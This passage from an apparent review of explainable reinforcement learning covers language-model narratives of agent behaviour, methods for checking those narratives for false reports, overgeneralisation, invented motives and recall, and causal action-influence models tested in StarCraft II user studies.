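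The program stores the captions in order, with the episode number and the reward so far. Admoni and colleagues recorded 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent. Their "goal-directed" agent, which has a wide field of view, takes about 20 steps per episode in the *Unlock* world, so the language model had about 1,000 captioned steps to summarise.

These steps go into a prompt, the text that instructs the language model. The 2025 version by Admoni and colleagues gives the prompt in full. The prompt includes the goal of earning reward by opening the door, the possible actions and the limit of 70 steps. It also lists topics to cover, including recurring patterns, how the agent handles obstacles, how much its actions vary and its field of vision. Early prompts without such a list produced text that was too general.

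A sample language-model summary of the goal-directed agent reuses much of the prompt. Its headings closely follow the requested topics. It describes opening the door as the agent's aim, which was already in the prompt before the first recorded step. It also includes the conclusion that the agent had a limited range of perception, but the prompt already included the possibility that the agent might see only part of the grid.

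The language model also wrote that the agent had "an ability to avoid simple traps and dead ends", although according to the prompt the room has no obstacles except its outer walls. The summary refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers had logged 50. The error probably came from the 70-step limit.

If the recording is too long for the language model's input, the program splits it into pieces, has the model summarise each one, and then has it summarise the summaries. Admoni and colleagues needed this for Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which even one episode can be too long. Splitting can hide rare events. If an agent walks into a zombie twice in each of five pieces, each partial summary might leave the collisions out as exceptions, and the final summary would then omit something that happened ten times.

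A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different summary each time. SySLLM therefore collects several candidates, T₁ to T_K, and uses a second model to convert each one into a vector φ(T), a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program then calculates the centroid, or average, of these vectors and each candidate's distance from it:

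c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T_K)) ÷ K

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

The program ranks the candidates by distance from the centroid and keeps the middle one, which was the fifth closest of ten in the 2025 version. The reasoning is that summaries near the centroid tend to be general, while distant ones have more detail about particular situations. If a recording is split, the program repeats the selection for every piece. With five pieces and ten candidates each time, the language model would write 60 texts to produce one summary.

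The program keeps one candidate whole, including any claim that the other nine lack, rather than merging all ten, although Admoni and colleagues describe the result as a consensus-style narrative. It measures distances only between candidates, not between each candidate and the recording, so a mistake that all ten share will survive. The researchers list faithfulness among their aims, but they assess it afterwards, by asking people to judge the finished text.

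In *Unlock*, a short-sighted agent sees only a patch of 3 by 3 tiles. According to the language model, the agent "follows a right-wall method, moving forward until encountering an obstacle before turning". A user could not see this in any single step and would have to watch a lot of footage to notice it.

However, the phrase is less precise than it sounds. One participant in the user study understood the agent's strategy as always turning right when it hits a wall, but keeping a wall on the right requires turning left at the corner of a room. The participant also thought the summary had revealed the agent's code, although the language model had received only captions of the agent's behaviour.

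### Motives that the recording does not contain

The language model fills such gaps from its background knowledge. For example, it wrote that an agent trained to cross a strip of lava was "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". The recording shows that the agent stayed out of the lava, but no caption addresses whether anything in its network deserves to be called awareness.

The clearest case is an agent that chooses every action at random, which Admoni and colleagues included as a baseline in Crafter. The language model correctly described the agent's repeated attempts to make tools without the necessary materials. It then explained that the agent did not understand what it needed and did not learn from its failures. Both statements are trivially true, but they suggest a mind that is trying and failing, when the program was only drawing random numbers.

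In the sample summary of the goal-directed agent, the language model wrote that variations in the agent's route might be a form of exploration that helped it to "discover and adapt to new optimal paths". But the researchers recorded this agent after training, when its policy no longer changed, so it could vary its route by chance but could not adapt. The idea probably came from texts about reinforcement learning, which often discuss exploration and adaptation.

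Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured this tendency to assume a familiar motive. In their simulated disaster area of 20 rooms, an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are under the rubble. The researchers programmed the two agents to follow one of three strategies, so they knew the true strategy behind the agents' behaviour. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else.

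An engineer who moves east may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. The language model GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were rescuing, as the name of the game suggests. In 20 ambiguous cases where the agents were searching, it never identified the strategy. It did no better when it was also given examples of the agents' behaviour as lists of states and actions.

### A path through a decision tree

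Zhang and colleagues therefore put more selective information into the prompt. They first distil the agent's policy into a decision tree. For a given decision, a program collects the conditions on the tree's path to the resulting action, and a template turns them into sentences such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". For a searching engineer, most of the conditions are about which rooms somebody has explored, while for a rescuing engineer they are mostly about rubble. With this list, GPT-4 identified the searching strategy in 18 of the 20 ambiguous cases.

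The rest of the prompt contains the rules of the game, a note on how to read the conditions, and three worked examples. It also corrects the language model's assumptions, for example that rubble blocks movement in this game or that the agent must be acting sensibly.

In one worked example, the list has 32 conditions, most of them negative, and only two rooms on it contain rubble. A human expert wrote that the engineer may be moving east to clear the nearer of those two rooms. The expert inferred this plan, since none of the conditions mentions one, and the example shows the language model how to do the same. The writer still supplies the motive, but it now has to fit a short list of conditions.

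Part of the improvement may be due to the format, because language models may handle sentences better than rows of digits. The conditions in the tree path were in English, but the prompts without a tree path described each room by a row of ones and zeros, because a full observation would have taken too much space to write out.

The conditions also come from the tree, not the agent. The system gives an explanation only when the tree chooses the same action as the agent, which avoids some obvious errors. In one test world, the tree and the agent agreed on only 75% of decisions, so a user would get no explanation for one decision in four. Even when they agree, they may have arrived at the action in different ways.

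Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee that an explanation matches the agent's actual process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people have of why their pets do things. That is a fair standard for predicting the agent's next move in familiar surroundings, but it is much less reassuring for predicting what the agent will do in situations missing from the tree's training data.

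### Evidence chosen to fit the question

The designs so far give the language model the same type of evidence whatever the user wants to know. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's question instead. Its agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and must keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. Five copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, divide the work of explaining the agent.

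The coordinator matches the question to a tool and chose the right one for about 97% of 90 test questions. If no tool fits, it returns an error. The tools are ordinary programs:

- For "Which variable mattered most?", a version of SHAP for neural networks estimates how much each input contributed to the pump voltages.
- For "What is the agent trying to achieve?", the system simulates what happens next and splits the expected reward by time and by component, such as the water level in each lower tank.
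- For "Why not do something else?", it simulates an alternative and compares the results.

The alternative can be a set of voltages, a style of behaviour or a different policy. If a user asks for "more conservative" control, the coordinator turns the phrase into a number α between 0 and 1, and the system smooths the agent's actions:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

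Suppose the agent raises a pump from 2 volts to 8 and keeps it there. With α at 0.3, the conservative version goes to 3.8 volts, then 5.06, then 5.94. The word "conservative" doesn't specify α, so the language model adds information when it supplies a value, before any explanation is written.

For a different policy, such as a controller that only switches between high and low, the coder writes a program. The evaluator checks whether the program's behaviour matches the request. If the program fails to run or does the wrong thing, the debugger suggests a correction and the coder tries again.

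Finally, the explainer receives the question, the tool's output, and a description of the tanks, then writes a short answer. In one example, a user asked which variable contributed most to the agent's decision at a certain moment. The tool's output showed that the error in tank 2 had the largest effect on pump 1, with a contribution of +5.8. Based on this, the explainer wrote that "the agent is primarily adjusting v1 to correct Tank 2's deviation from setpoint", where v1 is the voltage of pump 1.

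The number describes how the output depends on the input, and the sentence presents that dependence as a purpose. The purpose is plausible here because the reward penalises exactly that deviation. The same step would be riskier for an agent that had learned a behaviour unrelated to its reward.

Much of what Kim and colleagues produce is a causal account in the sense used here, since the simulations change the agent's actions and compare the outcomes. The narrative then puts those results into words. Because the system relies on these simulations, it works only where engineers have the policy network and a simulator. It explains only particular decisions, so explaining the policy as a whole requires other methods.

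### Better drafts through search or training

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, kept the evidence fixed and varied how the language model used it. The University of Luxembourg team trained agents on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For each decision, the language model received the state, the action and a list of attributions, which score how much each feature of the state influenced the action. The researchers calculated the attributions from the agent's network using Integrated Gradients.

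The baseline was a chain-of-thought prompt that described the physics of the task, the agent's goal and some common errors, and guided the language model in reasoning to an explanation in one pass. For example, if the lander's tilt and rotation have the highest scores, a good explanation is that the agent fired its left engine to correct a leftward tilt and rotation.

The second method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, to explore possible explanations. Each round, the search picks a draft that has scored well or that it has rarely tried, and the language model criticises and rewrites it. An evaluator, also a language model, then scores the new version. After four rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring draft.

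The evaluator's judgement limits how good the drafts can become. Belouadah and colleagues found that a stronger evaluator generally improved the results more than a stronger critic did. The evaluator scores an explanation's logic and its agreement with the attributions, but it also awards up to two points for fluency. If the other two scales also go up to two points and the program adds the scores, a fluent draft that loses a point on each would tie with an entirely correct draft that scores zero for fluency.

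The third method is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote 500 explanations for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand. The fine-tuned language models needed only the state, the action and the attributions, because they had learned the physics during training. In general, search helped the larger language models most and fine-tuning helped the smaller ones.

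Fine-tuning makes the method similar to Frogger again, since one language model learns to write what another would have written. But the explanations depend on the attributions, so two agents that take the same action can get different explanations if their attributions differ.

The table shows what each design would give the language model when the key agent picks up the key, and whether that input could reveal if the agent's choice depends on the lock. It covers the case where all the recordings come from locked rooms.

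| Design | What the language model receives | Could it reveal whether the lock matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | The room before and after, and the action | No, the input is the same for both policies |
| SySLLM | Captions of every step in 50 episodes | No, every caption of the door describes it as locked |
| Zhang and colleagues | The conditions on one path through a tree | No, a tree can't learn to use a feature that never varies |
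| TalkToAgent | The output of the tool that fits the question | Not if SHAP uses these recordings as its reference, since a feature that always has its average value gets a score of zero |
| Belouadah and colleagues | The state, the action and the attributions | Possibly, if the method compares the locked door with a reference input in which it is open |

### Patterns over many steps, and follow-up questions

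Narratives are most useful for patterns that are spread over many steps and that nobody has thought to look for, such as the right-wall habit. A HIGHLIGHTS reel would show this habit only by luck, because walking along a wall rarely puts much reward at stake. The logical formulas of Hayes and Shah describe one action at a time, and only in terms that a programmer has already defined. Someone could count how often the agent turns each way at a wall, but they would first need a reason to do so.

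The summary of a trained Crafter agent is even broader. According to the language model's text, the agent reliably gathers resources and makes basic tools but struggles with advanced achievements, and it manages its supply of drink better than its food and health. To reach the same conclusion, a viewer would have to track several quantities at once over episodes that average more than 200 steps. Claims like these are useful even before anyone has confirmed them, because an engineer can use them to decide what to measure.

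Generated narratives are still hypotheses. Lu and co-workers (2025), cited by Belouadah and colleagues, found that current language models struggle to reconstruct an agent's intentions or policy from its recorded interactions alone. A narrative's descriptions of what happened therefore deserve more trust than its account of the agent's intentions.

The other strength is that a user can ask questions in ordinary words. SySLLM produces a fixed text, and Admoni and colleagues leave user questions to future work. But according to Belouadah and colleagues, a 2023 version of the decision-tree system already handled requests for clarification and "what if" questions.

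With TalkToAgent, an engineer who has learned that the agent is correcting the level in tank 2 could then ask what a simple on-off controller would have done instead. In the published example, the system wrote that controller, ran it for 200 simulated seconds and reported that the level in tank 1 fell sharply below its target while tank 2 overshot. The engineer can ask for this without knowing SHAP or the simulator's code.

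Kim and colleagues warn that the wording of an answer can change between runs, even with the same settings. The output of the built-in tools stays the same, and the system plots it beside the text, so a user who gets two different answers to the same question can check both against the same plot.

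## Checking whether a generated narrative is true of the agent

Most generated narratives come without a plot to compare them with, so someone has to check the text itself. A single fluent paragraph can contain four kinds of error, each of which needs a different check.

A false report describes something that did not happen. Admoni and colleagues list "Jumps gap consistently" among the claims in SySLLM's summary of an agent in Lava Gap, a MiniGrid world where the agent has to get past a strip of lava. MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through the gap.

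Overgeneralisation means extending a true observation to cases where it doesn't hold. According to another SySLLM summary, the goal-directed agent in *Unlock* "completes episodes efficiently, averaging 15–25 steps". The average is right, but in 7% of test episodes the agent never opened the door.

A generated narrative can include a motive that isn't in the recordings of the agent. In a world with a red and a blue door, the language model wrote that the agent opens the red door first, "optimizing reward accumulation". The recordings show that the agent opens the doors in that order, but an agent that went for anything red would do the same.

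The fourth error is recall, in which a language model presents what it knows about a familiar environment as something it observed. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues) gives the record of a crash in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Over the last 50 steps, the craft's tilt grows from about 29 to 118 degrees. A language model that recognises the game might write that the craft came down too fast, because landers often crash that way. The claim might be true, but the model would have written it whatever the numbers were.

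### Comparing the text with what experts saw

For the 2025 version of SySLLM, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who had trained agents themselves. Three watched videos of two *Unlock* agents, and the other three watched agents from four other MiniGrid worlds. Each video lasted about 120 seconds. The students then wrote their own summaries, following instructions similar to the language model's prompt.

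The researchers split every summary into single claims. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that the language model's summary also contains, with half a point for a partial match. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expert accepts, with half a point for partial acceptance. To measure it, the researchers showed each expert the claims in the summary that the expert had not made and asked whether they were right. If an expert accepts 9 of a summary's 12 claims and partly accepts 2, the summary's precision is 10/12, or about 0.83.

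Mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision 0.819. The 2026 version keeps the same MiniGrid scores and adds two agents from Crafter, which raises the means to 0.840 and 0.839. It is unclear who rated the Crafter agents. According to the text, the raters were three of the original six experts, but they are numbered 7 to 9 in the results table.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that the summaries contained little hallucination. That seems generous, since a precision of 0.84 means that the summaries scored about a sixth below the maximum. For example, all the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Checking is not an action in MiniGrid, so no video could have shown it.

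The experts are also an uneven yardstick. For the goal-directed agent, the summary covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's, although both had watched the same agent. When they judged whether claims matched, they gave identical scores 70% of the time. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.72. (Such a correction can't raise a figure, so the two numbers must count agreement in different ways.)

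Two minutes of video can be enough to show that a report about something common is false, but may not include a rare exception to a general claim. Also, experts in the precision test say whether they agree with a sentence they have just read, and it is easy to agree with a plausible one.

The main weakness of expert checking is that it can't confirm an agent's motives. The summary of the random Crafter agent had the highest precision, 0.929, and it included the claim that the agent failed because it lacked understanding. The experts saw only the agent's behaviour, so they could agree that it acted as if it didn't understand, but they could not confirm why it acted that way.

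Admoni and colleagues also support some claims with performance figures. For example, they cite the goal-directed agent's 93% success rate as evidence that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But the short-sighted agent, whose summary describes a right-wall method, opened the door in 77% of episodes, so success is weak evidence for any particular strategy. Counting how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door would test the claim directly.

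### Turning sentences into rules and running them

If a text describes when the agent takes each action, a program can follow it as instructions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* does this with explanations generated from recorded data using a template. For each action, the method groups similar states and keeps the conditions that the frequent states in each group share. The researchers also tried generating the text with three language models, but these left out some of the information and presented some of the rest badly.

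The program then turns each sentence back into a rule with a condition and an action. It finds the recorded states that meet the condition and weights the rule by the share of them in which the agent took that action. To predict the action in any state, the program adds up the weights of the matching rules for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If no rule matches, it uses the rule whose condition is closest to the state.

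The rules can then be tested in the same two ways as a decision tree, by measuring how often they choose the agent's recorded action and how well they perform in the agent's place. The table shows results for Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and for a simulation in which agents tilt mobile-phone antennas. "Levels" is the number of categories, such as "low" and "high", into which the program divides each feature.

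| Task | Levels | Agreement with the agent's actions | Result with the rules in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 87.9% | Episodes used 69.7% of the time limit |
| Mountain Car | 7 | 89.0% | Episodes used 87.5% of the time limit |
| Antenna tilt | 2 | 70.4% | Reward of 0.544 per step (the agent earned 0.554) |
| Antenna tilt | 6 | 80.2% | Reward of 0.505 per step |

In both tasks, the rules that agreed with the agent more often performed worse when used to control the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the rules matched about 73% of its actions but earned only 17% of the highest score, because a few wrong moves at critical moments let the pole fall. Performance therefore shows whether the text is good enough to do the task, but it is a poor measure of whether the text describes this agent.

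Agreement with the agent's actions is closer to a measure of faithfulness, but the researchers measured it on the same recordings the sentences came from. The ten test episodes also used the same random seeds as the first ten recorded episodes, so they began in the same positions. Neither test provides much evidence about unfamiliar situations.

A free narrative would be harder to test in this way. Someone could write the right-wall method as a rule, but not a phrase such as "moderate adaptability to threats", which the language model used to describe a Crafter agent. Converting a narrative into a rule also removes motives, so "It picks up the key to open the door" and "It picks up every key it sees" become the same rule in a locked room.

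### Hiding the name of the game

A claim can pass both of these checks even if the language model ignored the recording and relied on memory. To test for this, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues collected 44 failures in Lunar Lander and 47 in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. They asked three language models, GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, to explain why the agent failed each time.

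For the Lunar Lander failures, the researchers repeated the request but disguised it by removing every mention of the game's name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe each state. GPT-5 scored all the explanations on six scales, judging correctness by comparing each one with an explanation written by a person.

When the name was hidden, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 but rose for DeepSeek-R1. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 also scored higher for conciseness and helpfulness, so a reader relying on the helpfulness scores would have missed the drop in correctness.

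The drop in correctness is consistent with these two models having relied on memory, but it may also reflect the loss of legitimate information in the game's name, for example that the craft is supposed to land upright. Losing that information could hurt even a writer who read every number carefully. The differences were modest, and the researchers suspect that their disguise was too light to suppress what the models remembered. A better test would keep the name and change the physics, for example by swapping the left and right engines, so that what the models remember no longer matches the recording.

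Another weakness of the scores is that GPT-5 judged its own explanations as well as those of other models. One of the researchers reviewed all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but the team calls this a plausibility check because only one person did it. The method also measures a tendency across many explanations, so it can't identify which sentence in a particular narrative came from memory.

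### Agents whose strategy is known in advance

Zhang and colleagues could check the motives GPT-4 gave for their search-and-rescue agents because they had programmed the agents' strategies. A human expert graded 20 GPT-4 explanations for each type of situation, checking separately whether each named the right strategy (such as searching before rescuing) and the right goal.

When a searching agent was still several steps from its goal, explanations based on a path through the decision tree identified the right strategy in 90% of cases but the right goal in only 25%. A narrative can therefore describe an agent's general strategy correctly but misidentify its current goal.

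The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation, a check that needs no access to the agent's reasons. Accurate predictions did not mean that the explanations were true. In the case just described, the predictions were right 95% of the time even though most explanations named the wrong goal, apparently because it was enough to know that the agent was exploring.

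The reverse happened with rescuing agents one step from their goal. Every explanation named the right strategy and goal, but only 40% of the predictions were right. The tree path covers only the conditions for the current action, so the explanation contains little information about what comes after that action achieves the goal.

The tree path led to fewer hallucinations than the alternatives. GPT-4's explanations sometimes contained more hallucinations when it received lists of recorded states and actions than when it received no behavioural data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model made fewer assumptions when it had no data. They found no significant correlation between hallucination rate and prediction accuracy, so accurate predictions do not guarantee that an explanation is true.

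Readers cannot reliably catch hallucinations either. In a study with 29 participants, the statements they marked as false or illogical had no significant relationship to the actual hallucinations.

Of the agents discussed here, only the scripted ones allow a stated motive to be checked against a known answer, because their strategy is written into the program. Good results on scripted agents are a reason to trust the method more, but they don't confirm any particular narrative about a trained network, which has no written strategy to check against.

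### Language models as judges

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model. The evaluator that Belouadah and colleagues used can detect a sentence that attributes an action to the wrong feature. But if the feature attributions themselves are wrong, it will give a higher score to a text that repeats the mistake. Choosing drafts by its scores also favours drafts that it scores too highly, so a high score from the same evaluator would then be weak evidence that the chosen draft is true.

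*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of human and model judges. The agents in this study are language models that answer questions by searching the web, running code and reading documents. Unlike reinforcement-learning traces, their logs contain written reflections and tool outputs.

Vineis and colleagues first build a structured report from the agent's log. They split the user's question into separate requirements, such as finding a particular date. At each step, the report records whether the agent acts as if it has settled the requirement, and whether the log contains evidence for this. The report separates evidence in the agent's own writing from evidence that a tool returned. Each positive entry must point to a place in the log, and a program deletes entries with invalid pointers. A language model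 then writes the narrative from the report alone.

If an agent gives a date that appears nowhere in its log, the report labels the requirement "ungrounded". The narrative can then state that the date is not in the log instead of including a made-up source for it.

A human annotator filled in the same kind of report for 32 logs. The new method's reports matched the human ones with a mean score of 0.816 out of 1, compared with 0.061 when a language model filled in the whole report in one go. The gap is this large partly because one wrong detail in an entry makes the whole entry count as an error. The human rater still found narratives based on the low-scoring reports at least partly faithful to the log in 87% of cases, but fewer than half were complete enough. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing or misclassified details rather than outright false statements.

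Only 48% of the narratives that a language model wrote directly from the log were at least partly faithful, compared with 100% of the narratives from the new reports.

The researchers then compared the human ratings of 86 narratives with those of a model judge. To rate faithfulness, the human rater used the original log, while the judge used the structured report. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

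| | Faithfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on good or bad | 74% | 67% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Narratives the human rated bad that the judge also rated bad | 14 of 16 | 11 of 33 |
| Rated good by the human | 81% | 62% |
| Rated good by the judge | 60% | 80% |

The model judge caught nearly all the unfaithful narratives but also rejected about 20 that the human had accepted, so it is useful for deciding which texts a person should reread. It was far too lenient on overall quality, approving 83% of the narratives written directly from logs, while the human approved 22%. A model judge seems to do much better with a specific reference to check against than with a general request for a rating, although the faithfulness and quality columns also measure different things.

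For the key agent, a structured report could list the episodes in which it turned towards the nearest key, with pointers to the steps. A writer restricted to this list could hardly claim 70 episodes when there were 50, or "always" when there were exceptions. But Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the log contains. Even the entry for whether an agent treats a requirement as settled is inferred from its next action.

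### Why a motive can pass every check

The table shows which errors each check can catch.

| Check | False report | Overgeneralisation | Invented motive | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison | Yes, if the video shows the behaviour | Partly, since exceptions may be missing from the video | No, only implausible ones | Only if the claim is visibly false |
| Conversion into rules | Yes, for claims about states and actions | Yes, if the recordings contain exceptions | No, the conversion removes motives | Only if the claim conflicts with the recordings |
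| Hidden names | No | No | No | Yes, as a tendency across many texts |
| Scripted agents | Yes | Yes, if the tests include exceptions | Yes, but only for the scripted agents | Yes, if the script departs from what the game suggests |
| Structured report | Yes | Yes, if the report covers every recording | It can flag a motive as unsupported | It can flag a claim as unsupported |

Using several checks together makes the first two errors much less likely to go undetected. Claims about motives are harder to verify because most of these checks compare the narrative with behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several motives.

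Only one of the two key agents described earlier responds to the lock. Suppose all the recordings come from locked rooms, and the narratives about both agents contain the sentence "It fetches the key because the door is locked". The sentence is false of the agent that ignores the lock, but experts would find it reasonable for both. A rule based on it would match every recorded pick-up. A language model could write it without recognising MiniGrid, and a structured report could cite a locked door each time. Even a writer with an excellent record on scripted agents could make this mistake, because no recording shows either agent with an unlocked door.

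## Causal models of what the agent's actions bring about

Researchers build a causal model of an agent's world to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the earliest models an expert decided what affects what, while in later ones algorithms infer this from recorded behaviour.

### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous, and an equation determines its value from its direct causes. In a drawing of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

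An invented model of the key agent needs only three variables. Let S be the width of the room in tiles, K the step at which the agent picks up the key, and D the step at which it opens the door:

K = 2S

D = K + 3S

A wider room delays both events, because the agent has further to walk. In a room 4 tiles wide, the agent picks up the key at step 8 and opens the door at step 20. In a room 5 tiles wide, these events happen at steps 10 and 25. Someone who only watches will notice that when the agent gets the key two steps later, it opens the door five steps later.

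Suppose an experimenter freezes the agent for two steps on its way to the key in the 4-tile room. This intervention replaces the first equation with K = 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so D is 10 + 12 = 22. The door opens two steps later, whereas the observed difference was five steps. The other three came from the width of the room. Width is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

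We can also use the equations to answer counterfactual questions about a particular episode. If the agent got the key at step 8 and opened the door at step 20, the room must have been 4 tiles wide. Keeping that width and changing K to 10 gives D = 22 again. Changing D, however, does not affect K. If the experimenter opens the door by hand at step 5, the equation for D no longer applies, but K is still 8.

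According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a structural causal model can represent any environment in which an agent operates, and every standard reinforcement-learning problem implicitly contains one. The main difficulty is determining the model's equations.

### An expert draws the arrows

Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere adapted these models to reinforcement learning in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their action influence model ties each arrow to an action, so a variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. In the key agent's world, "door open" would depend on "holding the key" only when the agent toggles the door.

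Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army. Nine variables describe the state, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit or attack. When the agent trains a unit, the number of army units depends on the numbers of depots and barracks. The reward variables are the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed, the only two variables with no arrows leading out of them.

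The expert supplies only the arrows, and regression fits the equations while the agent trains. The program stores every step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws records at random and uses each one to update only the equations for that record's action. A record of building a supply depot, for example, updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the directions of the arrows by hand much more easily than they can specify the full dynamics of a game, and can then test those directions against data.

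To answer "Why A?" when A is building a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings. A long chain would overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the first variable the action changes, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves.

Answering "Why not B?" requires a second set of values, representing the conditions under which B would have been the better choice. The program compares the two sets and reports the differences. In the published example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks.

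| | Workers | Supply depots | Barracks | Army units | Enemy units destroyed | Enemy buildings destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual values for "build barracks" | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs. A template turns this difference into the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

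The table suggests a more useful answer, that the agent has one depot and would need three before barracks made sense. The sentence leaves out both numbers. It also calls a depot "more desirable", which the calculation doesn't show, since the two rows have the same reward values. The 3 is hard to trace, because by the published definition the program simulates the variables that follow from building barracks, and supply depots are not among them. Madumal and colleagues describe the 3 as the optimal number of depots at that moment, which suggests that it comes from a separate prediction.

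### What 120 viewers learned from the chains

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in four groups of 30. One group only watched the agent play. A second also received "relevant variable" explanations, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version whose graph included the game's smallest individual actions.

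Participants watched five 15-second clips. The groups with explanations could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, and those with causal explanations saw the relevant part of the graph beside the text. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. For four of these clips, participants needed a chain they had already seen, with different values, and for the other four they had to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so somebody who always chose "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

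| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |

The causal explanations did better than video alone (p = 0.006) and relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The second comparison is more informative because both groups received text and a diagram. The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline, so adding more of the causal graph did not help and may have hurt.

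Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. But although their predictions had improved, they did not report understanding the agent significantly better, and the explanations made no significant difference to their trust in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

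### Actions that enable other actions

The same four researchers then studied how people explain an agent. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they collected 240 explanations from 30 participants, who each predicted an agent's next action eight times and explained their reasoning. The researchers labelled the ideas in each explanation by hand. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game. References to time came third, and were mainly about what the agent would do later. One participant wrote, "The AI will want to have barracks so that it can then train soldiers".

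Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water freezes, and someone slips on the ice. The storm made the fall possible but didn't directly cause it. Similarly, picking up the key enables the agent to toggle the door, and toggling the door brings the reward. The original action influence model can contain this chain, but its shortened answers go from the first effect to the goal and omit the later action.

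The new system therefore adds a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences one step at a time, to predict the later action that depends on the current one. In one StarCraft II example, the explanation for training marines (basic soldiers) is that the agent has too few units and that training more will let it attack.

The researchers concede that the structural equations in their earlier work model the environment, so the equations explain why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. To represent the choice, the new system adds a small decision tree trained to imitate the policy. Its explanations use only the tree conditions that also lie on the causal chain.

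Predicting the agent's action from the equations requires assuming that the agent will take whichever action corrects the state the most. The decision tree predicts the action directly and has only as many endpoints as there are actions. In CartPole, which has two actions, the tree therefore consists of a single question.

| Task | Actions predicted by the best-fitting equations | Actions predicted by the small tree |
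|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

In Mountain Car, the equations failed to predict 30% of the agent's actions. A user who treats the causal chain as the agent's reason for acting would often expect the wrong action, even if every causal link in it is correct.

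Ninety people tested the combined explanations on three tasks built with StarCraft II. The agent fought an enemy in the first task and rescued a missing unit in the second. In the third, the participant and the agent had to build something together, so participants chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. Each participant did all three tasks, with a different type of explanation each time, and made four choices per task.

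| Task | No explanation | Causal chain | Chain with the enabled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% correct | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The published results give two slightly different figures for the causal chain in the first task.)

The new explanations did better than no explanation in all three tasks, but they did better than the older causal chains only in the joint task (p < 0.001). That task may have favoured them, because naming the action that the agent's current move makes possible comes close to telling a partner what to do next.

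The results are weaker for the original causal chains, which outperformed giving no explanation only in the first task (p = 0.019). In a second test, which compared participants' scores, that difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). The benefit in the 120-person study may therefore depend a good deal on the task.

### Finding the arrows in the data

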